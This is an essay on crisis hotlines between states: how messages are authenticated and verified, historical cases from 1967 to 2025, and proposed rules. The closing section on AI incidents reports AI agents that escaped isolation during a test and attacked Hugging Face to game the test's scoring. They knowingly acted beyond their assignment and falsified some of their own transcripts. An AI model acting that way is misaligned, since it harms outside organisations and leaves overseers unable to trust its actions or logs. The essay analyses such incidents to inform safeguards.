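Participants in the Geneva workshop on crisis communication instead stressed requiring cryptographic information "at every stage", according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Suppose a president's office signs a message, the hotline terminal adds its own signature, and the receiving terminal checks both. If someone added a false sentence to the message before it reached the hotline terminal, the terminal's signature would still be valid, but the office's would fail. With only the terminal's signature, the receiver would not detect the change.

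Cryptographic signatures are a stronger basis for a hotline than biometrics, but the two can be combined. A fingerprint or iris scan could unlock a private key stored on a device, which would then use the key to sign the message. The scan would make a stolen device harder to use. A government that could make only one improvement should start with the keys.

### Checking a suspect recording

Governments may also want to use a hotline to ask about material that did not come through it. For example, Washington might ask Moscow about a video spreading online that shows the Russian president announcing a nuclear strike on Poland.

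American analysts would first save the earliest copy they could find and calculate its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters any part of the file. Both governments could then be sure that they were discussing the same file. But social media sites often compress videos, so copies of the same speech may have many different hashes. The request should therefore also include the web address, the time the video appeared and a transcript. These details would also help Russian officers find their own copy, since they might reasonably refuse to open a file from a rival government in case it contained malware.

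The wording of the question matters too. If Washington asked only whether the video was real, Moscow could truthfully say no even if somebody had merely cut a few seconds from a genuine announcement. Better questions would be whether the president spoke these words, when and where, and whether editing has changed their meaning. Washington should ask separately whether Russia has ordered the strike, because a fake video could coincide with a real order.

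The reply should repeat the hash, the questions and the random number from the request, and Moscow should sign all of it together. If Moscow signed only the word "fake", someone could attach the reply to a different video.

A message should also state who checked the facts and how. In 2008, three days after the hoax call to Zardari, an Indian foreign ministry official told American diplomats that Mukherjee had made the call. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* reports that India's national security adviser contradicted her later that day. The American ambassador suspected that she had misinterpreted notes that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari phoned. A signature would not have corrected her mistake, but asking her how she knew might have.

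Washington would then check the answer against sources Moscow does not control. Analysts could look for the original broadcast, find out where the president was that day, examine the video for signs of editing and see whether satellites show unusual activity at Russian bases. If the video came from a Russian state television broadcast, a denial would be hard to believe even with a valid signature.

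All this would probably take from tens of minutes to several hours. That is too slow for a missile warning, but in a longer crisis it could stop a fake from shaping opinion. A fake confession attributed to Pakistan's spokesman shaped opinion this way in May 2025. The two governments could save time by agreeing on a standard request form beforehand.

### What content credentials add

Governments could prevent some of these questions by signing genuine recordings when they publish them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for this called Content Credentials. It is meant to help people understand where a digital file came from, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

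In the system that C2PA (2025) describes, a camera, an editing program or a publisher attaches statements about who made a file, and how, when and where. It then signs the statements in a way that ties them to that file. A viewer's software can check the signature and detect later tampering. An established type of digital certificate links each signing key to an organisation or device.

If the Kremlin signed its official videos, analysts could compare a suspect clip with the signed original and see what a forger had changed. But Paquin (2025) warns that attackers who cannot forge another organisation's signature might mislead people with a similar name, much as scammers use lookalike web addresses. Analysts could avoid this by checking the videos' signatures against a key that the Kremlin had given them directly.

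A valid credential also does not prove that the content is true. C2PA states that its specifications provide a way to check whether the information about a file's origin is correctly formed, belongs to that file and is free from tampering, but not whether it is true. Someone could, for example, use a camera that signs its recordings to film a deepfake playing on a screen, and the recording would carry a valid signature.

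A missing credential proves very little because use of the standard is voluntary. Paquin adds that people can remove credentials deliberately and that incompatible file formats can strip them by accident. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of genuine recordings of leaders circulate without a credential, compared with 99% of fakes. The likelihood ratio for a missing credential is 0.99 divided by 0.95, or about 1.04, so its absence should hardly change anyone's mind. If a government signed every official video and websites preserved the credentials, perhaps only 5% of its genuine videos would lack one. The ratio would then be about 20, which is useful evidence of a fake. Watermarks, which are hidden in the content itself, can help by recovering missing credentials.

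Even if governments signed every official video, that would not help anyone judge a supposed leak. No government would sign a secret recording of a general ordering a surprise attack, so a genuine leak and a forged one would both be unsigned. Forgers who understood this would present their work as a leak. Content credentials are therefore of limited use against Chaudhry and Klein's problem of false intelligence, because intelligence services mostly deal in material that its owner did not mean to publish.

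### Authentic messages that are not sincere

A government planning a nuclear attack can sign a false denial with the same keys it would use for a true one. The signature, the random number and the iris scan would all be valid. A denial alone is therefore still weak evidence of innocence, even when nobody doubts who sent it.

The military line between American and Russian forces in Syria shows how trust can fail even when both sides know exactly who they are talking to. Steins writes that the line worked well at first, but that Russia later began using it for ambiguous threats, and each side came to question the other's sincerity. Before one attack, Russia warned American forces to leave a position they held. The Americans replied that they were staying, but Russia misread their intentions and attacked anyway, suffering dozens of casualties.

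Signatures make lying slightly riskier, because the recipient can show a signed lie to allies or the press. This may matter to a government that expects to need their trust later, but it would hardly deter one that was about to start a nuclear war. The risk of exposure may also discourage leaders from offering concessions in writing. For private messages, the two sides could instead use a shared secret key. The recipient would know the message was authentic, but could not prove it to outsiders because either side could have produced it.

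An official who sees a valid signature may also relax and believe the message. Designers could reduce this risk by having the terminal display "sent by the Russian government" instead of "verified". Operators could then attach a separate note listing which claims in the message their own side had confirmed.

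## Using a channel during a crisis

Governments with a secure line to a rival have often hesitated to use it, misunderstood each other or refused to answer. They have also stopped fighting within hours of a call. The best-documented cases come from two wars in the Middle East.

### The Six-Day War, 1967

The Moscow–Washington hotline carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, the morning Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union backed Egypt and Syria, the United States was close to Israel, and each superpower feared that the other would intervene. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, none longer than 500 words, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). They had not used the line in the previous three weeks, while Egypt expelled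 UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran, so it did nothing to prevent the war.

Kosygin's first message called for an end to the fighting and asked Johnson to influence Israel. It arrived at 7:59 a.m., according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and Johnson answered at 8:57. Because the message lacked urgency and mentioned only the fighting between Israel and Egypt, Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials had drafted it before the war and sent it partly to gain time. They concede that Soviet leaders may not have known yet how far the war had spread.

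One exchange is especially relevant to forged evidence. Soviet media had falsely reported that American forces were taking part in the attack on Egypt. In his 6 June *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson objected and pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American aircraft carriers were. Soviet officials then asked their own ships in the Mediterranean, which had seen no American planes join the fighting, and the story disappeared from Soviet media. Johnson's complaint worked at least partly because he referred to something Soviet forces could check. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported. American diplomats went on rebutting the story, and Johnson complained the next day that it had led to mob attacks on embassies and a break in relations with seven Arab countries.

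On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, since Soviet commanders might otherwise have wondered why the planes were heading towards the war. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Nobody knows whether Soviet officers would have misread the flights, but this is probably the best example of a leader explaining a military movement before a rival could misinterpret it.

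Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin threatened to take necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria but made no threat in reply. He wrote that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and asked Kosygin to press the Syrians, which Kosygin did. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

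Simon and Simon attribute the outcome mainly to the level-headed American response. Kosygin had also ended his threat by asking for Johnson's views, which gave Johnson something to answer. But the speed of the exchange had a drawback. A Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to sound out an American official over lunch about how the United States would react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had already finished their argument by then, so the information would have come too late if they had handled it badly.

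### The October war, 1973

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the superpowers arranged a ceasefire that took effect on 22 October. Israeli forces kept advancing and trapped an Egyptian army. On 23 October, Brezhnev protested over the hotline and asked for joint action to enforce the ceasefire (Brezhnev, 1973, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*). His message arrived at 12:36 p.m., and Richard Nixon replied at 1:10 p.m.

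The exchange was quick but settled little. Brezhnev vouched for the Arabs, while Nixon wrote that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire. Documents collected by the National Security Archive indicate that Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had given Israel what amounted to permission to violate it. Brezhnev therefore had good reason to distrust the American message, even though it was authentic.

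The more dangerous message reached Washington at 10 p.m. on 24 October, apparently through the Soviet ambassador rather than the hotline. In this second letter, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together. If the United States refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Kissinger and Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, thought the Soviets were exploiting Nixon's weakness during the Watergate scandal. The United States raised the alert level of its forces, including nuclear forces, to shock Moscow into backing down. Nixon's written answer did not reach the Soviet embassy until 5:40 a.m., according to the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*.

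Soviet troops did not go to Egypt, but that may not mean the alert succeeded. Radchenko (2018), in *Brezhnev and Nixon*, argues from newer evidence that the Soviet behaviour was bad crisis management and not an attempt to subvert American influence. If that is right, American officials mistook a clumsy proposal for a calculated challenge. They could have asked Brezhnev what steps he had in mind, which would have taken perhaps an hour.

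The leaders used the hotline again on 26 October, for a more practical exchange. In his *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to talk to Israel about food and medical supplies for the trapped army.

| Date | What the Soviet leader sent | Time until the American reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 1967 | A call to end the fighting | About 1 hour |
| 6 June 1967, morning | Terms for a ceasefire | About 5 hours |
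| 6 June 1967, evening | Acceptance of a ceasefire resolution | About 2½ hours |
| 23 October 1973 | A protest about the broken ceasefire | 34 minutes |
| 24 October 1973 | A threat to act alone, apparently not sent by hotline | Nearly 8 hours |
| 26 October 1973 | A message about the trapped Egyptian army | About 1½ hours after the White House had the full text |

Even the fastest of these replies took almost five times as long as the seven minutes a president might have to consider a missile warning. People caused most of the delay. On the evening of 6 June 1967, Johnson approved another message to Kosygin at 7:45 p.m., but operators did not begin sending it until 8:23. It reached Moscow five minutes later. Faster equipment would have saved very little time, but drafting a reply in advance might have saved a good deal.

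### The military line in Syria

Officers can often talk sooner than leaders, but a line between officers can fail just as badly, as the American–Russian line in Syria did. On 17 September 2016, aircraft from the American-led coalition bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. A Russian officer called to warn the Americans, but waited for his usual contact instead of giving the message to whoever had answered. The American military's investigation found that the wait lasted 27 minutes, during which the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes. The coalition stopped bombing within minutes of receiving the warning.

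The line's worst failure was probably one that Steins describes, in which Russia warned the Americans to leave a position and then attacked it. This seems to have been the battle near Khasham on 7 February 2018, but the Pentagon gave a different account. It said American officers had called the Russians about a force gathering nearby, and the Russians had promised not to attack. When the attack came, the Russian command said the attackers were not its people. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of them, including Russian mercenaries.

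These versions differ on who warned whom, but both sides could clearly reach each other. In the American version, the officers on the Russian end either did not control the attackers or would not admit that they did. The denial did not help the people on the ground, but it may still have kept the battle from spreading, because it let the United States strike the force without treating the fight as a war with Russia.

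### India and Pakistan, 2022 and 2025

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. The two countries had a military hotline, but India did not promptly use it to explain the launch. Pakistan's military described the incident in public the next day, and India admitted the launch on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. India later dismissed three air force officers.

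The missile was in the air for only a few minutes, so even a prompt call might not have arrived before it landed, but the call could still have arrived before Pakistan decided how to respond. Indian officials may understandably have wanted to find out what had gone wrong before they said anything, but all Pakistan urgently needed to know was that the launch was a mistake and that no more missiles were coming. For two days, Pakistan's restraint was the main protection against escalation.

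The same military line worked much better at the end of the fighting in May 2025. Pakistan's director of military operations, Major General Kashif Abdullah, called his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, at 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May. They agreed to stop all firing and military action at 5 p.m. and to talk again two days later. Each country accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held.

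Ghai later said that he had also tried to contact Abdullah just after India's first strikes on 7 May, to explain them, but that the Pakistani side had brusquely turned him down. Between the two calls, the fighting had become more dangerous and American officials had pressed both governments to stop, although India denies that mediation produced the ceasefire. The line probably helped the two armies quickly carry out the decision to stop, but it probably did not bring about that decision. As Chatham House argues, a reliable channel succeeds largely when both sides have an interest in a resolution.

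### Russia's "dirty bomb" calls

On 23 October 2022, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, phoned his counterparts in the United States, Britain, France and Turkey and told them that Ukraine was preparing to set off a dirty bomb. Russia's top general repeated the claim to the American and British military chiefs the next day. Vladimir Putin later said he had ordered Shoigu to make the calls. The American, British and French governments quickly issued a joint statement rejecting the claim and warning Russia not to use it as a pretext for escalation.

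It was unclear whether Shoigu was telling the truth, or even believed what he said. Better authentication would have made no difference, because nobody doubted who was calling. Sinovets, whose argument Drollette summarises, thinks the claim was a deliberate pretext. Some of the public evidence was poor. Slovenia's government recognised one photograph published by the Russian foreign ministry as an old picture from Slovenia's radioactive waste agency.

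Ukraine answered by inviting inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. They visited three sites and reported on 3 November, eleven days after Shoigu's calls, that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. Their findings were much stronger evidence than a Ukrainian denial, because the inspectors did not work for Ukraine, and Russia had helped identify where they should look.

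It is unclear whether the inspections changed any Russian plans, but they made it harder for Russia to convince other governments of its story. The calls also gave Western officials a chance to respond before anything had happened, which may have been useful whatever Putin intended.

### When China does not answer

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said the balloon was for surveillance, while China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. Immediately afterwards, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The countries' defence ministers did not hold substantive talks until April 2024.

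Several American officials had already complained that China was not interested in picking up the phone, according to *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022). The refusal in 2023 did little immediate damage, because the balloon was already down and neither side was preparing to fight. A refusal would be much more dangerous after a collision between warships. When a government often refuses calls, its rival also has little way to tell ordinary displeasure from preparation for an attack.

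China has reasons to be cautious about crisis channels. Tong Zhao of Carnegie said at an event described by Walker and Wehsener that Chinese officials fear adversaries will use them to spread disinformation. The fear is reasonable given how Russia used its calls in 2022. A 2023 Chinese working paper also argues that broader security conditions should improve before communication does. Steins sees this as a way to stall, but China may also see little reason to make American patrols safer when it wants them to stop.

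The American case is still stronger during an emergency. Two governments that disagree about whether a patrol should have taken place can both want to know whether a collision during it was deliberate. They might find it easier to agree on a duty to acknowledge urgent messages, without committing to discuss policy, than on a general promise to keep talking.

Sometimes a call cannot reach a leader. On 11 September 2001, Putin tried to call George W. Bush because American forces had gone on higher alert, but the White House could not connect him to the president's plane. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, spoke to Putin instead and explained the alert. Putin told her that Russia had called off a military exercise. This worked because Rice knew what American forces were doing and Putin accepted that she could speak for Bush.

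### Messages that change on the way

A sincere leader and an attentive rival can still misunderstand each other if officials alter the message along the way. Casler and Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, call this transmission noise. They divide communication into four steps: the sender puts a meaning into words or actions and sends them, then the receiver picks them up and interprets them. Most research on failed communication looks at whether the receiver believed the sender or misread the message, but Casler and Jost look at what happens inside the sending government.

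In their account, noise arises mainly when officials don't know what the leader wants, or when they know but disagree and send something else. Both are more likely in "closed" institutions, where leaders and officials lack regular meetings and clear procedures. Dictatorships as well as democracies can have open institutions in this sense.

The evidence comes from India before and after it reformed its government institutions. In the summer of 1962, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru was willing to negotiate with China over their disputed border and had dropped the demand that Chinese troops withdraw first. None of the many notes his foreign ministry sent the Chinese embassy in June mentioned this. In late July, the Indian defence minister, Krishna Menon, met the Chinese foreign minister in Geneva. The Chinese proposed a joint statement promising further talks. Menon had no instructions and had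 to cable Nehru, who approved, but his answer arrived after the Chinese delegation had left.

Chinese leaders concluded that Nehru did not want to talk. When India sent a more conciliatory note days later, they took it for a trick, partly because Indian troops had been firing on Chinese positions. The two countries went to war that October. Arthur Lall, an Indian diplomat who was in Geneva, later thought another round of talks might have prevented the war.

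By 1965, India had a cabinet committee that brought the prime minister together with diplomatic and military officials, and it met almost daily during that year's war with Pakistan. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri would discuss withdrawing troops but would not negotiate over Kashmir. Indian officials consistently repeated both points. Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, at first doubted that India would withdraw, but by late December he understood Shastri's position. The two countries reached an agreement at Tashkent in January 1966.

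Casler and Jost consider several other explanations. Chinese and Pakistani leaders both distrusted India at first, so distrust alone cannot explain the difference. India's foreign ministry had fewer staff in 1965 than in 1962, which counts against the idea that it had become better resourced. A stronger objection is that the talks with Pakistan followed a ceasefire and had Soviet help, while those with China took place as tension was rising. They reply that skirmishes with Pakistan continued and that Ayub expected little from talks. This only partly answers the objection, and two cases from one country cannot show how large the effect usually is.

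Neither case involved a hotline, but Nehru had told the Chinese ambassador in person that he was interested in talks. Officials in Beijing still weren't sure what his position was, because so many other Indian messages and actions suggested the opposite. A direct message from a leader, whether sent by hotline or not, may therefore achieve little if the foreign ministry and the army contradict it. Casler and Jost add that governments tend to see a rival as more centralised than it is, so they often mistake its confusion for deceit.

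Something similar happened on the hotline in 1967. The Soviet leadership settled its position on the night of 5 June but did not send it to Johnson for about ten hours. By the time his reply arrived, the American and Soviet ambassadors at the UN were already meeting. That evening, the Soviet ambassador accepted a simple ceasefire resolution. Simon and Simon read Kosygin's next message as confirming the acceptance, but Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, remembered thinking that Kosygin wanted to back away from the resolution. Johnson's advisers apparently had to decide which Soviet position to answer.

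### When the line goes dead

Equipment failures can also look like attacks. In 1961, an accidental failure cut off American bomber commanders from NORAD and three missile-warning sites at once, and they wondered whether an attack had begun. A modern failure could be harder to explain, because a cyber attack and a software fault may look the same for hours.

The Institute for Security and Technology ran an exercise in Geneva in February 2026 with four fictional nuclear-armed states. Players had trouble telling deception from technical faults, which made it hard to choose between diplomacy and force. Messages sent through intermediaries were easier to authenticate but took longer, and the crisis moved faster than the players could check what they had heard.

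These findings are preliminary. The published summary omits how many people took part, what decisions they made and whether any of the fictional states used nuclear weapons. The findings identify a plausible way for a crisis to get worse, but they cannot show how likely real leaders would be to mistake a fault for an attack. Governments could test this by including accidental and deliberate failures in their own exercises and recording how often officials correctly guess which is which.

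### Rules for using the line

In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2021) accepts that states can use hotlines to make threats but considers them cheap insurance. Agreed rules would make hotlines more dependable. Steins proposes voluntary standards that include staffing the line at all hours, avoiding escalatory language and authenticating messages. The cases suggest more specific rules for each stage of an exchange.

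**The first message** should go out before the sender knows the full explanation. It should state what has happened, what the sender's forces are doing now, what the other side can check, and when the next message will come. After the missile accident in 2022, India could have sent something like this:

> One of our missiles crossed your border at about 18:45. We did not intend to launch it. It has no warhead. We have ordered all similar units to stop work and are not preparing any other launch. We do not yet know the cause. We will write again by 19:30.

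An early message may be partly wrong, so the sender should separate what it knows from what it is still checking. It should also give the message to whoever answers. The Russian officer in 2016 waited for a familiar contact instead. Walker and Wehsener recommend settling in advance who decides to send a message, who writes it and who may act if those people are unavailable. Duty officers should be allowed to share the facts in the sample message without asking permission.

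A complete ban on threats would be a mistake because, if a government really is about to intervene, its rival is usually safer knowing. A warning should name the action that would prevent the intervention and ask for an answer, as Kosygin's did in 1967. It should also avoid vague phrases such as "appropriate steps", which leave the rival to guess what the government will do.

**The reply** should start with an acknowledgement from the duty officer within a few minutes, even if the leader needs hours to answer. The acknowledgement should repeat the main points of the message, so that the sender can correct a misunderstanding early, and give a time for the full reply. A government that is too angry to negotiate can still send an acknowledgement.

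If it has time, the receiving government should ask about anything ambiguous before raising the alert level of its forces. If it raises the alert anyway, it should explain why over the same line and say what would allow it to stand down. Without an explanation, the rival may think an attack is coming. That is a reason to explain the alert even though, as some officials will object, doing so might weaken the signal it sends.

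When either government sends a message over the channel, it should give the text to its own ambassadors, commanders and UN delegation at the same time. Otherwise, an official who has not seen the message may contradict it. The government should also pause any military activity that conflicts with the message, or explain why the activity is continuing.

**The follow-up** should report what each side found when it checked. In 1967, Kosygin said nothing about his ships, which left Johnson arguing against a charge that Soviet officials already knew was false. After any agreement, each side should send the other a written account of what it thinks they agreed, as Chatham House recommends for meetings. Human translators should compare the versions, because machine translation can miss differences that matter in a diplomatic text.

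The two sides should also set the time of their next contact before ending the current one, as the Indian and Pakistani officers did in 2025. If the line fails before then, they should switch to a second channel agreed in advance and, if that fails, to a trusted third country. Neither side should treat the loss of contact by itself as evidence of an attack. A government that plans to shut the line for maintenance should announce it well beforehand.

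## Handling an incident caused by an AI system

When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, Indian officers knew the missile was theirs. An accident caused by an AI system could be harder to explain. If the system broke into another country's military network without orders, its own government might not know, and the victim would have good reason to suspect an attack. The designers of the older hotlines assumed that a government would know roughly what its own side had done.

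### Agents that attacked without orders

The best evidence that this could happen comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself over many steps. The attack involved no nuclear system.

OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, but mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On 11 July, roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic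 scoring worked so they could get a passing score on the impossible tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

The test shows that agents can attack an outside organisation when nobody has told them to, and can do so in large numbers. It doesn't show that they could break into a nuclear command network, which is presumably much better protected. The agents had also been asked to hack something, so they were more likely to attack an outsider than agents doing office work would be.

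Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This was closer to an international incident because the victim was a foreign government. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the breach, but China or Russia might have suspected it if the portal had been theirs.

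### Human authority and red lines

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for such cases. Both are members of a long-running US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

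Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might struggle to tell an accidental attack from a deliberate one. Jiang wants explicit red lines barring AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

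Sisson's rule and Jiang's red line on nuclear command systems would both still permit a cyber attack on a missile-warning network if a person ordered it. Such an attack could frighten the victim just as much as an accidental one. A ban on all cyber attacks against nuclear command systems would be safer but harder to agree on, because both militaries may want to keep the option.

A government's promise cannot restrain an agent that ignores its instructions. To prevent something like the Hugging Face attack, governments would have to turn the promise into duties for developers, such as testing hacking agents only on isolated networks and keeping a reliable way to shut them off.

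Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues found that states still have no shared definition. Some may mean that a person must approve each action, and others that a person supervises the system and can step in. In a fast cyber exchange, a supervisor might have only seconds to step in, so supervision might provide little control.

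China and the United States define nuclear command and control differently. Su and colleagues explain that the Chinese term refers mainly to software and applications in technical command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and directing forces. American officials would probably think an AI attack on a warning radar crossed the red line, but Chinese officials might disagree. Negotiators could avoid this disagreement by listing the protected types of system, such as warning satellites, radars and the links that carry launch orders.

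Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. It would let a government tell its rival that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The third message may be the most useful because it is the most likely to be true in the first hour.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, and both governments published lists of their agreements.

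Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of what the two countries agreed. They would set up an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Their militaries would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The American list, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*.

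Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" (SI) because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, so he probably doesn't mean anything narrower than AI. But a channel for "SI incidents" could seem to exclude a fault in a simple image-recognition program, even one that helped to analyse missile warnings. The final text should define which incidents the channel covers.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the agreements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. The agreements were easier to accept because they do not limit either country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026), Trump said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes"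 and that he did not want to open up American AI to China. An incident channel requires neither, but it does require a government to admit that a system in its country has gone wrong.

The follow-up has been slow, at least in public. On 10 November, Bessent said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) describes the incident channel only as something the two countries had agreed to establish. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account in Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, mentions neither a working channel nor a signed military memorandum, and the declaration the two leaders issued with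 Putin the same day did not mention AI.

It is unclear whether the channel or the memorandum was in place by early December. Officials planning for a crisis should assume they will have to use the existing lines. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). That meeting would be a natural deadline for announcing who will staff the channel.

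The agreement also leaves out Russia. The United States and Russia could use the lines they set aside for cyber incidents in 2013, since an intrusion by an AI agent is a cyber incident too. According to War on the Rocks, President Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. That precedent was a complaint about something Obama thought Russia had done on purpose, so admitting to an accident would be a new use of the hotline.

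### One incident, worked through

Suppose an American company is testing its AI agents' hacking skills during a week of tension over Taiwan. At 18:20 GMT, some of the agents get out of the test network, break into a Chinese satellite communications firm, and use its computers to work on their task. Nobody at the American company knows that the firm also carries data from a military early-warning radar. At 18:40, the extra traffic cuts off the radar's data for 11 minutes. Chinese officers trace the intrusion to servers in the United States.

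The two countries would first need a rule about what triggers a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In this example, a rule based on harm would fail because the Americans could not see the harm. Triolo's trigger would work, but it might produce so many notices that officers stopped reading them carefully.

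A sensible compromise would be to require an urgent notice if an agent has entered a government, military, energy or communications network, or if its developer cannot confirm that the agent has stopped. Less serious intrusions could go into a regular summary. The company could apply this rule using only what it knows, without guessing what the Chinese firm does for the military.

The channel should also carry questions, because the victim may notice the incident first. Sisson told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. In this case, only China would know that the incident affected such systems, and Chinese officers might not want to reveal what the satellite firm carried. They could mark their question as urgent enough for the leaders without explaining why.

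The channel should cover AI that misleads people as well as AI that breaks into networks. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report written by AI almost brought Washington and Beijing to war in the spring of 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran. It is hard to judge how close they came without knowing who believed the report. But the officials who received it would have had to raise it themselves, because the other country would have seen no intrusion to ask about.

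Triolo points out that before they could notify each other of an incident, both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably some dedicated technical staff. An American company should report to a national duty office, which would check with the military and send the notice to China. The company should not write to the Chinese military directly, because it cannot say what American forces are doing.

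It's not obvious which American office that would be. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, but responsibility in Washington is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, according to The Straits Times. If the planned military memorandum produces another line, the two governments should send the same text over both lines and give each incident a number, so that officers know they are discussing the same event.

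Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by The Straits Times, argues that Chinese officials will not communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which could take days. China has refused to answer calls in the past, which makes this worry more serious. It would help if both leaderships approved a standard form in advance, so that duty officers only had to fill in the facts.

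If everything went unusually well, the company might notice the intrusion at 19:05 and the American duty office might send this at 19:40:

> This is message 1 about incident 14. AI agents from a test at an American company entered computers at a Chinese satellite communications firm without permission, at or before 18:20 GMT. The American company started cutting off their access at 19:10. We cannot yet confirm that all of them have stopped. We have found no order for this and are checking with our military and intelligence agencies. We have not raised the alert level of our nuclear forces. We attach the internet addresses the agents used so that you can block them. Please tell us if you still see activity. We will write again by 20:10.

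The sentence about orders is cautious because a duty officer may not be cleared to know about secret operations, and an American intelligence agency might have deliberately entered the same network. If the officer flatly denied any government involvement and China then found that other intrusion, Chinese officials would probably disbelieve the true part of the message as well.

Later messages could say more, as the evidence improved.

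| Time since discovery | What the sender might be able to say | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | An AI system has entered your network, and we are trying to stop it | The addresses to block, and anything the other side can see of the sender's forces |
| Several hours | When the agents entered, which accounts they used and whether they appear to have stopped | Connection records that match the victim's own |
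| Days | What task the agents had and whether anyone ordered the intrusion | Complete transcripts and interviews with staff |
| Weeks or months | Why the agents behaved as they did | Repeated experiments with the same models, and a search of their training data |

Investigators should rely on records that the agents could not reach, especially those of network providers and the victim, because the agents may have falsified their own logs. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked on ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts that it evaluated. If the American list of connections matched Chinese records that Washington had never seen, the list would be hard to dismiss as an invention.

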